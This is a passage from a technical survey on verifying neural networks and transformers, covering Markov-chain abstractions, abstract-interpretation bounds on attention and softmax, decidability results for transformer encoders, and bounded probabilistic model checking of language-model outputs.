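The choice between a DTMC and an HMM is just as unsettled. In LUNA, the five best settings for every task and model all used a DTMC, but in PoLLMgraph the HMM performed much better. The two studies have overlapping authors and similar methods, so their opposite results make it hard to believe that either kind of chain matches something in the network.

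Showing that a chain describes the computation would require different experiments. One would test whether the chain predicts the next abstract state on new text better than guessing from how common each state is. A stricter one would replace a hidden state with one from another abstract state and check whether the model continues as the chain predicts, much as Dai and colleagues did with beliefs.

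### State and transition coverage on transformers

DeepCruiser's coverage measures need only recorded traces, so anyone could compute them for a language model. LUNA comes close to this with a measure that counts the states and transitions that appear in the test data but not in the chain. Song and colleagues use it to judge whether the chain is complete enough, whereas DeepCruiser used coverage to judge whether the tests were complete enough. The measure had no consistent relation to how well LUNA detected abnormal behaviour, with correlations between −0.33 and 0.42. Song and colleagues mention generating test cases as a possible future use of LUNA.

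*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, lists coverage measures for transformers separately from those for recurrent networks. One measure for recurrent networks divides the range of each cell-state unit, part of an LSTM's memory, into intervals and counts how many the tests reach. It is unclear whether anyone has used abstract states and transitions to guide the testing of a transformer and found more faults that way.

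Such an experiment would face two difficulties that DeepCruiser avoided. When a language model writes freely, there is often no single right answer, and a small change to a prompt can legitimately change the output. Du and colleagues could add noise to a recording and still know the right transcript, so they could recognise a fault automatically.

State coverage also reveals less about a transformer than about a recurrent network. A recurrent network's hidden state holds everything the network retains from earlier inputs, so if an abstract state covers a small enough region, testing one input that reaches it gives some evidence about other inputs that reach it. A transformer also uses the keys and values stored from earlier tokens, so a test suite could visit every abstract state and still miss most of the situations in which the model uses those states.

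## Bounding a transformer's outputs by abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation pushes a whole set of inputs through the network at once, so it can give guarantees about inputs that nobody has run, which a Markov chain built from traces cannot do. The set rarely keeps a simple shape, so after each layer the verifier replaces it with a simpler set that contains it. If the simpler sets add too many extra points, the final bound is too loose to be useful.

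### Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds

Suppose two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Interval arithmetic stores a separate range for each result, here −2 to 2 for both. If the next layer adds $z_1$ and $z_2$, interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4. The true sum is $2x_1$, which stays between −2 and 2. The computed range is twice as wide because the separate ranges don't record that $z_1$ and $z_2$ depend on the same inputs.

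A zonotope keeps track of this. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes it as a sequence of affine forms with common generators. Each coordinate is a constant plus fixed multiples of shared noise terms, which can each take any value from −1 to 1. In the example, $z_1 = u_1 + u_2$ and $z_2 = u_1 - u_2$, so their sum is exactly $2u_1$. Zonotopes therefore pass through linear layers without loss.

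ReLU is different if its input $z$ can have either sign, for example if $z$ lies between −1 and 2. A zonotope has to stay linear in its noise terms, so the verifier can replace $\max(0,z)$ with

$$\tfrac{2}{3}z + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}u_{\text{new}}$$

This band contains the ReLU curve over the whole range. Every such unit adds a noise term, so zonotopes require more computation in deep networks.

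Linear bounds enclose each unit's output between two linear functions. For the same ReLU, the upper bound is $\tfrac{2}{3}(z+1)$, and the lower bound can be $\alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. The area between the two lines is 3 when $\alpha = 0$ and 1.5 when $\alpha = 1$. CROWN, a widely used verifier from 2018, uses whichever of these two slopes gives the smaller area.

The verifier then substitutes backwards, layer by layer, until it has a bound on the margin (the score of the correct class minus that of its rival) in terms of the inputs alone. Suppose it finds that the margin is at least $3x_1 - 4x_2 + 2$ near the origin. If the input moves from the origin by at most $r$ in Euclidean distance (the $\ell_2$ norm), this expression is at least $2 - 5r$, so the certified radius is 0.4. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ may each move by up to $r$ (the $\ell_\infty$ norm), the bound is $2 - 7r$. If $r$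 limits the sum of the absolute changes (the $\ell_1$ norm), the bound is $2 - 4r$.

Recurrent networks fit this scheme once the verifier unrolls them into one layer per time step. Ko and colleagues (2019) bounded the products in LSTM gates with planes found by gradient descent. Shi and colleagues considered this too slow for transformers. Other researchers trained LSTMs and convolutional text classifiers to make interval bounds tight, which avoids the need for a better verifier but doesn't help with networks that are already trained.

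### Why attention is harder to bound

Suppose a query entry $q$ is between 1 and 2 and the matching key entry $k$ is between −1 and 3. The product $qk$ reaches its minimum and maximum at endpoints of these ranges, where the products are −1, 3, −2 and 6, so $qk$ lies in $[-2, 6]$.

Linear bounds on the product follow from multiplying quantities that can't be negative. Since $q - 1 \geq 0$ and $3 - k \geq 0$,

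$$(q-1)(3-k) \geq 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad qk \leq 3q + k - 3$$

and since $k + 1 \geq 0$ as well,

$$(q-1)(k+1) \geq 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad qk \geq -q + k + 1$$

On their own, these two planes give the same range, −2 to 6. They help when $q$ or $k$ appears again later. For $qk - k$, treating $qk$ and $k$ as separate intervals gives −5 to 7. The planes give $qk - k \leq 3q - 3 \leq 3$ and $qk - k \geq -q + 1 \geq -1$, so they give the exact range, −1 to 3.

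The error of the upper plane is $(q-1)(3-k)$, which is at most 4, the product of the two ranges' widths. Halving both ranges cuts the largest error to a quarter. Planes are therefore accurate for small changes to the input, but they lose accuracy quickly in later layers, where the ranges have already grown.

Softmax causes a different kind of error. If there are two scores, $s_1$ and $s_2$, each between 0 and 1, the first weight is $1/(1+e^{s_2-s_1})$. It is smallest when $s_1 = 0$ and $s_2 = 1$, and largest when $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 0$, so it lies in $[0.269, 0.731]$. By symmetry, so does the second weight. A verifier that applies intervals to the exponentials, the sum and the division in turn gets a much wider range, $[0.184, 1.359]$, which includes weights above 1.

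Even the correct ranges allow both weights to be 0.731 at once, for a total of 1.462. If both positions hold the value 10, the true output is exactly 10, whatever the weights are. Bounding each weight separately gives an output range of 5.38 to 14.62.

Attention also spreads uncertainty across positions. In one of the networks that Shi and colleagues verified, the queries have 256 entries over all heads, which are attention operations that run side by side in a layer. If only one word of a 32-word sentence changes, the first layer multiplies two uncertain vectors only when it computes that word's score with itself, which takes 256 products. After that layer, every position is uncertain, so the second layer needs $32^2 \times 256 = 262{,}144$ products of two uncertain factors to compute its scores, and more to combine the weights with the values.

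### The first verifier for transformers

In 2020, Shi and colleagues built the first verifier for transformers, using planes like those above. They computed the planes with a fixed formula, without a search. To bound softmax, they bounded the exponential and $1/y$ with lines above and below, then treated the division as multiplication by $1/y$.

The researchers also had to limit the amount of computation. Backward substitution gives tight bounds, but through an attention layer it needs a separate matrix to relate each pair of positions. They therefore computed the bounds of each attention layer going forwards, directly in terms of the few words that may change. For later layers, they substituted backwards only as far as the latest attention layer and from there went directly to the input. With $n$ positions, this reduces the number of matrices by a factor of about $n$.

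In a test on narrow networks, with Euclidean changes to one word in Yelp reviews, full backward substitution certified an average radius of 0.947 in 140 seconds. The combined method certified 0.946 in 26 seconds, while the fully forward method certified only 0.599 in 12 seconds.

The combined method's certified radius fell steeply with depth. The next table gives the average radius over word positions in ten test sentences for each dataset, again for Euclidean changes to one word. It also gives the distance to the nearest vocabulary word that flips the answer. SST is the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews.

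| Layers | Yelp: certified radius | Yelp: nearest flipping word | SST: certified radius | SST: nearest flipping word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.483 | 1.005 | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| 2 | 0.149 | 1.103 | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 1.090 | 0.173 | 0.590 |

On Yelp, the certified radius falls with depth from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word that flips the answer. Some of the gap between the radius and that distance may be real fragility, since a vector that corresponds to no word could flip the answer at a shorter distance. But the distance to the nearest word that flips the answer hardly changes with depth, so looser bounds probably explain most of the decline.

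Shi and colleagues modified the networks they analysed, leaving out the layer normalisation step that divides each vector by its standard deviation. This tightened the bounds and kept accuracy about the same. They did not attempt BERT because no method at the time could bound it tightly.

The researchers also used the bounds to estimate how important each word is to the model's answer. If a small change to a word can flip the answer, that word should have a small certified radius, so they ranked words with smaller radii as more important. To check the ranking, they used SST's human ratings of single words to compute how far each word is from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 2. The words ranked least important by certified radius averaged 0.01, while those ranked least important by gradients averaged 0.40.

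### Zonotopes, better softmax bounds and splitting

In 2021, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues introduced DeepT, which uses multi-norm zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope lets every noise term vary separately, so it can represent a box exactly but not a ball. For a vector with 256 entries, the smallest box around a ball of radius $r$ has corners at distance $16r$ from the center, so a verifier that starts from the box has to cover many inputs outside the ball. A multi-norm zonotope also has noise terms whose joint $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ norm is limited, so it can represent the ball exactly.

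*Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) mentions two further techniques in DeepT. One reduces the number of noise terms, which would otherwise grow with each nonlinear step. The other adds the constraint that the softmax weights sum to one. In the example with two values of 10, that constraint alone would give the exact answer.

Several later methods improved the bounds on softmax. Most verifiers stop before a classifier's final softmax, because it doesn't change which class scores highest, but they can't skip the softmax in a transformer's attention layers. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) replaces the earlier linear bounds with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. These can follow softmax more closely than linear bounds and can still be used in convex optimisation.

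A verifier can also work out the worst combination of weights directly. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) describes Vertex-Softmax, a method by Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi that computes the tightest possible bound from the score ranges when the values are fixed. It sorts the positions by value and, for every possible cut-off, sets the scores above it to their maximum and the rest to their minimum. With values of 4 and 10 and scores between 0 and 1, this gives an output between 5.61 and 8.39. Bounding each weight separately gives a wider range, from 3.77 to 10.23.

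For networks that control machines, *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) represents the softmax outputs as polynomials in shared noise terms. Because the noise terms are shared, a bound on the difference between two outputs accounts for the dependence between them.

Branch-and-bound reduces the error by splitting ranges. In the product example, cutting the range of $k$ at 1 gives two cases, each with a largest error of 2 instead of 4. The verifier bounds each case separately and accepts the property only if it holds in both. But the number of cases can double with every split. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2025) extended this technique from ReLU to general nonlinearities. Their method also covers vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much like words.

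A verifier can also use a bound with adjustable parameters, which it can tune to the problem because the bound is sound at every setting. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. Ataei points out that the method still bounds the query-key product and softmax in separate steps.

### Refinement through added ReLUs

BuFFeT, the method in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, tunes the planes around each product. Its authors, Liu, Zhang and Zhao, noticed that the formula from 2020 always uses the same one of two equally valid upper planes. In the running example, the other follows from $(2-q)(k+1) \geq 0$:

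$$qk \leq f_1 = 3q + k - 3 \qquad\text{and}\qquad qk \leq f_2 = -q + 2k + 2$$

The first is worst at $q=2$, $k=-1$, and the second at $q=1$, $k=3$. Taking the smaller of the two at every point would be better than either, but the result has a crease, and passing creased bounds through many layers takes exponential time. BuFFeT rewrites the minimum as

$$\min(f_1, f_2) = f_1 - \text{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2)$$

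and then uses the known lower bound $\alpha z$ for ReLU. This gives $(1-\alpha)f_1 + \alpha f_2$, which is again a plane and is sound for every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. Setting $\alpha = 0$ recovers the 2020 formula. The lower bounds work the same way.

With $\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the largest error in the example falls from 4 to 2, but the average error over the rectangle is 1 for every $\alpha$. Tuning $\alpha$ only changes where the error occurs, so it helps when it puts the error where later layers are least sensitive to it.

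BuFFeT has two versions. The rule-based version sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, depending on whether the input range of the added ReLU extends further below or above zero. But the published formulas always give a range that is symmetric around zero (−4 to 4 in the example), so the rule as printed doesn't determine $\alpha$. The measured results differ from the baseline, so the program must break the tie somehow, perhaps by using tighter ranges.

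The other version treats all the $\alpha$'s as variables and improves them with Adam, an optimiser normally used to train networks. Each step recomputes the bounds for the whole network and adjusts the $\alpha$'s to raise the lower bound on the margin. The program stops as soon as this bound is positive, because the answer is then certain.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao tested encoders with 1, 2, 3 and 6 layers, all with 8 heads and vectors of length 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer version of BERT. They trained each on SST and on Yelp and ran 140 verification tasks per network. In each task, one word's vector could move by a limited $\ell_1$ distance, and the program searched for the largest limit it could certify.

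With one layer, both versions did about as well as the method of Shi and colleagues. With six layers, the optimised version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large, and the rule-based version up to 1.8 times. For TinyBERT the factor reached about 2.7. These are the best cases, and the paper reports absolute radii only in plots. The average running times on SST, in seconds on two graphics processors, were:

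| Network | Shi and colleagues | BuFFeT, rule-based | BuFFeT, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.77 |
| 2 layers | 0.17 | 0.26 | 14.70 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 101.72 |
| 6 layers | 11.38 | 12.57 | 973.50 |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 | 5.27 | 281.07 |

So the optimised version needs about 16 minutes for one word in one sentence on the six-layer network.

A smaller test, on the three-layer SST network with the radius fixed, was less encouraging. Optimisation raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average, the curved softmax bounds from 2023 raised it by 1.18%, and the two together raised it by 1.61%. Gains this small suggest that neither the choice of plane nor the softmax bound was the main source of error in that network, though they can still matter if the bound is just below zero.

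The comparison also leaves out DeepT. Liu, Zhang and Zhao treat the 2020 method as the best available, although DeepT came a year later and was designed to be faster and more precise. So it is unclear whether BuFFeT improves on the best earlier radii.

### Bounding a whole attention head at once

All these methods bound one operation at a time. Ataei argues that this is a major source of error, because the worst cases of different operations need not occur at the same input. Suppose a vector with 768 entries moves by a total Euclidean distance of at most 1. The squares of the entries' changes sum to at most 1, but any one of them can reach 1, so a verifier that treats the entries separately bounds the sum at 768. Layer normalisation contains almost exactly this sum. For GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, Ataei calculates that such a verifier overestimates the quadratic part by a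 factor of 767, an error that better slopes can't remove.

The alternative is to bound a whole attention head at once. The method takes one head, a region for each token's vector, and one direction in which to read the head's output, and returns a number that the output can't exceed. It has four main steps:

1. Discard the parts of each vector that the head never reads. In GPT-2 small this shrinks the vectors from 768 entries to 192.
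2. Compute a range for every attention score.
3. Find the worst attention weights that these ranges allow, by moving as much weight as possible to the positions with the highest values. This takes almost no time and gives a first bound.
4. Compute a tighter bound with a conic program, a type of convex optimisation problem. Every product of two unknowns becomes a new unknown in a large matrix, and constraints on the matrix keep the products consistent with each other. Further constraints enclose the exponential inside softmax and make the weights sum to one.

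The final bound is the smaller of the two. If it is still too loose, the program can split the range of a score and repeat the calculation.

Ataei proves that the conic bound's error shrinks with the square of the radius, while the simpler bound's error shrinks only in proportion to the radius. Ataei also shows that a fast algorithm can find the exact worst case, softmax included, if the query is fixed, but that the problem is NP-hard even for two tokens if the query and a key can both vary within boxes.

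The experiments used all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and five prompts of 19 to 22 tokens. Every token vector in the context could move by a small fraction of its length. For heads that read five tokens, the next table gives the median error as a share of the full range over which the head's output can move. α-CROWN is a version of CROWN that tunes its slopes.

| Change allowed per token | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic bound |
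|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 19% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 64% | 53% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% |

At a change of 1%, CROWN's error was more than twice the movement it bounds. The conic bound was tighter in every case. Running α-CROWN for up to 500 steps changed the median ratio of its bound to the conic bound by less than 0.1%, which supports the claim that tuning slopes has little effect within one head. BuFFeT's larger gains came from networks with several layers, where a slightly tighter bound in one layer also narrows the ranges in the next.

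The conic bound is more precise than CROWN but much slower. CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per head, while the conic bound takes a median of 22 seconds with five tokens, 115 with nine and 382 with thirteen.

The method also bounds only one head's contribution, not the network's output, so it does not yet produce a certified radius to compare with those of Shi and colleagues or BuFFeT. Extending it to the output would mean carrying the bounds through the rest of each block and then through later blocks. For a test function built from one GPT-2 block, Ataei's formula predicts that the per-operation approach overestimates the quadratic part by a median factor of 140, and CROWN's measured bounds were even looser. A method that handled whole blocks jointly could therefore give much tighter bounds, but none exists yet.

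### Precision and cost in larger networks

Soundness carries over easily to transformers. Each plane, zonotope or curve comes with a proof that it contains the true values, and chaining sound steps gives a sound result. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run of Ataei's method, the optimisation program returned a supposed upper bound that was below an output the head could produce. An extra correction step fixes this. The guarantee also covers only the network analysed, and both BuFFeT and Shi et al. analysed networks with simplified layer normalisation.

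As depth increases, precision drops quickly and running time grows. On SST, the 2020 method takes 190 times as long with six layers as with one.

There is much less evidence about width. An attention score sums one product per query entry, so the products' errors add up too. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ offsets part of this, but the error still grows like $\sqrt{d}$ if every entry has a range of the same size. The measurements are mixed. On Yelp, Shi and colleagues' narrow network, with a quarter of the usual width, had an average certified radius of 0.946, compared with 0.483 for the full-width one-layer network. On SST, the narrow network did slightly worse, with 0.439 against 0.454.

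Longer inputs mainly increase the computation needed, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. Computing the conic bound became 17 times slower when the context grew from five tokens to thirteen. Language models now process many thousands of tokens, while Shi and colleagues used sentences of at most 32 words, and at most 16 when two words could change.

BuFFeT's six-layer encoder seems to be the largest transformer that any of these experiments certified from input to answer. Its layers have about 9 million weights, not counting the word vectors, compared with about 85 million in the layers of GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards. None of the certificates cover generated text.

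### Whether small changes to word vectors matter

A certified radius for text defines a ball around a word's vector. Users can type only actual words, and the ball may contain no word's vector except the original. Liu, Zhang and Zhao acknowledge this problem and say that applying their method directly to text may have limited practical value.

If only one word changes, a simpler way to get a guarantee is to run the network with every word in the vocabulary at that position and look at the answers. Shi and colleagues did this to find the nearest word that changes the network's answer. This method checks every possible substitution without approximation.

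A verifier is more useful when several words can change at once, because there are then too many possible sentences to test individually. If each of 20 words has five options, including the original, there are about $10^{14}$ sentences. But the bounds are also weaker when more words can change. The average certified radius for the three-layer SST network fell from 0.173 to 0.083 when two words could change instead of one, even though the sentences were shorter.

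One way to make the property more realistic is to choose a region that contains real alternatives. BuFFeT recommends combining its approach with that of Casadio and colleagues, who draw boxes around the vectors of meaningful words. Such a box has to stretch from one word to another, so it may well be larger than anything a verifier can certify on a network with several layers.

Ataei shows that for a single head, lists of allowed words are easier to handle than boxes. With five options for each of 20 words, finding the exact worst case requires computing only about 500 scores. This doesn't extend directly to a whole network, because after the first layer each position depends on every word, and the list of possible vectors at each position becomes enormous. Lists of substitutions also leave out other edits people make, such as adding words, deleting them and rephrasing whole sentences, which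 change the number of positions.

Small input changes are more natural for images and sound, where an input with a slightly different pixel or sample is still valid and could easily come from a different camera or microphone. These verifiers therefore suit vision transformers and transformers that act as controllers better than they suit language models.

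## What exact verification can decide

A bounding method can fail to certify a robust network. An exact verifier is sound and complete, so it always gives the right answer. Whether one can exist for transformers depends mostly on how long the inputs may be and how precisely the network stores numbers.

### Is there any input that the network accepts?

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a transformer encoder that accepts or rejects strings accepts at least one string. The paper calls this the satisfiability problem. Others call it the emptiness problem, because if the answer is no, the set of accepted strings is empty.

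Many safety properties reduce to whether an encoder accepts any input. Suppose an encoder checks configuration files and should accept a file only if a value follows every key. To verify this, one can build a second encoder that contains the first, plus an attention head that looks at the position after each key. The second encoder accepts the files that the first accepts even though some key has no value after it. The first encoder is safe exactly when the second accepts nothing.

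If a bad file exists, a program can find it by running the encoder on all possible files, shortest first. A safe encoder is harder to verify because this search never ends, so the program must show some other way that no bad file exists.

### Five theorems

A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every instance of it correctly in finite time. Decidable problems fall into classes according to how the computation they require grows with the size of the instance, which here is mainly the size of the network. In NP problems, a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In NEXPTIME problems, the check may take exponential time. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class.

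Sälzer and colleagues prove five results about satisfiability:

| Encoders | Inputs | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, expressive positions and scores | any length | undecidable |
| The same, with precision logarithmic in the input length | any length | undecidable |
| Any class that includes those in the first row | at most $n$ symbols | NP-complete if $n$ is in unary, NEXPTIME-complete if $n$ is in binary |
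| Fixed-width arithmetic, periodic positions, softmax or hard attention | any length | in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed-width arithmetic, arbitrary positions | any length | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

Hard attention here splits the weight equally among the positions with the highest score. "Expressive positions" means the vector for position $i$ contains $i$ and the running sum $1 + 2 + \dots + i$. The scores are expressive because each dot product passes through a small ReLU network.

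In the third row, the algorithm guesses a string of at most $n$ symbols and runs the encoder on it, whether $n$ is written in unary or binary. The complexity differs because the work is measured against the length of $n$ as written, and 1,000 takes a thousand marks in unary but ten digits in binary. The same amount of work is therefore polynomial in the unary length and exponential in the binary length.

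The fourth result depends on rounding. If every number has $b$ bits, it can take only $2^b$ values, so the encoder can't tell all long inputs apart. Sälzer and colleagues show that one can cut pieces from any very long accepted string without changing the answer. An encoder that accepts at least one string therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, so a program can decide whether the encoder accepts any string by checking only those up to that length.

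The proof of the last result needs encoders that reject strings above a certain length. With periodic positions, the period would have to be exponentially long, which would make the encoder exponentially large by the paper's measure of size. The fourth result therefore gives only an upper limit on the difficulty.

### How a tiling puzzle becomes a transformer

The undecidability proof uses a puzzle with a finite set of tiles and two lists, one of pairs that may go side by side and one of pairs that may go one above the other. The task is to fill a triangle whose rows have one, two, three cells and so on, with one given tile at the top and another at the end of the last row. No program can solve every such puzzle. Each row can represent the memory of a Turing machine (the standard model of a general-purpose computer) after one more step, and the right set of tiles makes the puzzle solvable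 only if the machine eventually halts, which no program can decide in general.

One can write a tiling as a string, row by row. In a triangle with three rows, position 1 is the top row, positions 2 and 3 are the next, and positions 4 to 6 are the last. For any given puzzle, the proof builds an encoder with four layers that checks such a string:

1. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column. One head attends to the positions whose running sum is smaller than the current position's number. For position 5, these are positions 1 and 2, with sums 1 and 3, so the tile is in row 2, counting from 0.
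2. In the third layer, three heads fetch the previous tile, the next tile and the tile directly below. From row $r$, the tile below is $r+1$ positions ahead, so the head at position 2 looks at position 4.
3. The feed-forward part of that layer compares each pair of neighbours with the lists and marks any violation.
4. The fourth layer collects the marks at the last position, and the encoder accepts if there are none.

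The encoder accepts exactly the valid tilings. A program that decided satisfiability would therefore also decide which Turing machines halt, so no such program can exist. The numbers in this construction grow only polynomially with the length of the string, so a logarithmic number of bits can store them exactly, which gives the second theorem.

### How much of this is due to self-attention?

Older networks are hard to verify exactly too. For a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs, deciding whether some input in a given region leads to a given output is NP-complete. Once a program guesses which ReLUs are active, the network is linear and the rest is easy to check, but with 300 ReLUs there are $2^{300}$ guesses. Siegelmann and Sontag showed in the 1990s that a recurrent network can simulate a Turing machine if it reads inputs of any length and stores numbers with unlimited precision.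 Whether such a network accepts at least one input is therefore undecidable, as it is for a transformer.

Undecidability doesn't require input-dependent weights, the feature that distinguishes self-attention. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) prove that satisfiability is undecidable for softmax encoders with two attention layers, no position vectors and no mask. The 2024 paper had left the question open for softmax. The new construction gives every position the same weight, so attention only computes averages.

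A transformer can multiply two proportions by averaging twice. For the string $aaabb$, the first layer can give every position the share of $a$'s, which is 3/5. The feed-forward part then keeps this number at the two $b$'s and replaces it with zero elsewhere. Averaging again over all five positions gives $\tfrac{2}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{5} = \tfrac{6}{25}$, the product of the shares of $b$'s and $a$'s.

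Products make it possible to test polynomial equations. For example, an encoder could accept exactly the strings whose number of $a$'s, $x$, and number of $b$'s, $y$, satisfy $x^2 - 2y^2 = 1$. It would accept $aaabb$, since $9 - 8 = 1$. Such an encoder accepts at least one string exactly when its equation has a solution in whole numbers. Deciding whether a polynomial equation has such a solution is Hilbert's tenth problem, and Matiyasevich proved that no program can solve it for all equations. The undecidability thus comes from averaging over inputs of unlimited length and storing the results precisely enough to recover exact counts, not from the query-key products that make transformers hard for bounding methods.

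Self-attention does make a difference to verification when precision is fixed but input length is not. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, point out that a recurrent network whose state holds $D$ numbers of $k$ bits each is a finite automaton with at most $2^{kD}$ states. A program can search this automaton for an accepted string without storing the whole automaton, so the memory it needs grows only polynomially with $kD$.

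Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that the problem is EXPSPACE-complete for transformers, so any exact method needs exponential memory in the worst case. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same strings is just as hard. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time for DFAs.

These transformers have no position vectors. Each position attends to exactly one other position, and masks control whether it may look left or right. The result therefore doesn't contradict the NEXPTIME bound, which concerns encoders without a mask. The hard cases rely on finding the closest earlier position that matches a query. If every head picks the earliest match instead, the problem is again in NEXPTIME.

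| Inputs and precision | Older network | Transformer encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Limited input size | NP-complete (ReLU) | NP-complete (limit in unary) |
| Any length, no fixed limit on precision | undecidable (recurrent) | undecidable |
| Any length, fixed precision | polynomial memory (recurrent) | exponential memory in the worst case (with a mask) |

Decoders that write intermediate text are even harder to verify. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that such decoders can compute anything a Turing machine can. Earlier proofs needed hard attention to track the machine's reading position on its tape. This proof instead simulates a machine that has only counters, because softmax attention is good at counting tokens. When the order of the input symbols matters, the construction also needs information about relative positions.

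Running an encoder on a single input shows whether it accepts that input. No program can always decide this for these idealised decoders, because they may keep generating tokens forever. Deployed models have a limited context window, so the exact Markov chain over strings makes such questions decidable, though only in principle.

### Small transformers with enormous automata

The EXPSPACE result is also a problem for automaton extraction, because the same construction yields small transformers whose equivalent automata are all huge. In a simplified version, a valid string encodes a table cell by cell. Each cell has a 2-bit column label and one bit of content, so a row has four cells, and their content bits form a 4-bit number. The first row must hold 0000, each later row the next number, and the last row 1111, so the shortest valid string has 16 rows.

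To check a cell, the transformer attends to the most recent earlier cell with the same column label, which is the cell directly above it. To find that cell, it compares only the bits of the labels, however large the table is. With $n$-bit labels, each row has $2^n$ cells and a valid string has $2^{2^n}$ rows. The string has 256 rows for $n=3$, 65,536 for $n=4$ and 4.3 billion for $n=5$, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially with $n$.

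If a DFA accepts any string, it accepts one with fewer symbols than the DFA has states, because a longer path would visit a state twice and removing the loop would shorten it. A DFA for these tables therefore needs more than $2^{2^n}$ states. A recurrent network has to keep the previous row in its state, which takes about $2^n$ bits. Bergsträßer and colleagues also show that every fixed-precision transformer has an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size, so the gap can't grow faster than that.

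So no extraction method can always return an exact DFA of manageable size, even for a small transformer. Equivalence queries are also a problem. The transformer for the tables rejects every short string, so L* would first propose a one-state DFA that rejects everything. Deciding exactly whether this DFA is correct requires solving the emptiness problem.

A test-based search for counterexamples would almost certainly fail even with 2-bit labels. The shortest accepted string then has 64 cells of several symbols each, and a random string of that length has practically no chance of being valid. L* would therefore stop with the one-state DFA, which would agree with the transformer on every string in the test set.

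These transformers are hand-designed worst cases. Bergsträßer and colleagues call the evidence mixed on whether training can find such compact solutions. The extraction experiments used tiny target automata, so they can't show whether trained transformers ever come close to this limit.

### Model checking of generated text

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) gets exact answers by considering only the next few tokens after a single prompt. Its tool, LLMCHECKER, builds a tree of possible continuations in which each state is a string. The tree is a small part of the exact chain over strings, and its transition probabilities come directly from the network rather than from recorded traces.

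The full tree is too large even for short texts. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ continuations of length five. LLMCHECKER therefore keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, stopping when their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or it has kept $k$ of them. It assigns the remaining probability to an extra end state and does not rescale the probabilities of the tokens it keeps.

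Suppose the prompt is "The exam was", with $\alpha = 0.8$, $k = 2$ and two new tokens. The most likely first tokens are "hard" (0.50) and "easy" (0.35). Together they reach 0.85, so the tool keeps both and leaves out the remaining 0.15. After "hard", the two most likely tokens are a full stop (0.60) and "but" (0.15). Their total is only 0.75, but the tool can keep at most $k$ tokens, so it stops there. After "easy", a full stop has probability 0.90, so the tool keeps only that token.

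| Path | Probability |
|---|---|
| "hard", full stop | 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.300 |
| "hard", "but" | 0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075 |
| "easy", full stop | 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315 |
| Left out at the first step | 0.150 |
| Left out after "hard" | 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| Left out after "easy" | 0.35 × 0.10 = 0.035 |

On this tree, the probability that the text contains "easy" is 0.35. The true probability could be as high as 0.625, because the word could also appear in the text left out at the first step or after "hard". The tree gives an exact lower bound, and the probability left out determines how much higher the true value may be.

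A separate program, the model checker Storm, computes such probabilities. Users write their questions in PCTL, a logic for statements such as "the probability of eventually reaching a state with this property". They also supply a function that scores each string, for example by counting words that refer to men or women. The results include:

| Prompt and question | Model | $\alpha$, $k$, new tokens | States | Probability |
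|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The player won because": leans male | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 255,085 | 0.0365 |
| The same prompt: leans female | Mistral-7B | 0.8, 15, 5 | 260,351 | 0.0030 |
| "Lolita, light of my life,": close copy of the novel | Gemma-2B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,843 | 0.06 |
| The same prompt and question | Gemma-7B | 0.9, 5, 5 | 1,823 | 0.33 |
| "Our story": always above a readability score | Gemma-2B | 0.6, 3, 10 | 3,906 | 0.0158 |

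The copyright result is the most convincing, because a lower bound is enough to show that a model does something undesirable. Gemma-7B continues the opening of *Lolita* almost word for word with a probability of at least 33%. A low bound does not show that a model is safe, since the bad outcome may be in the part the calculation left out.

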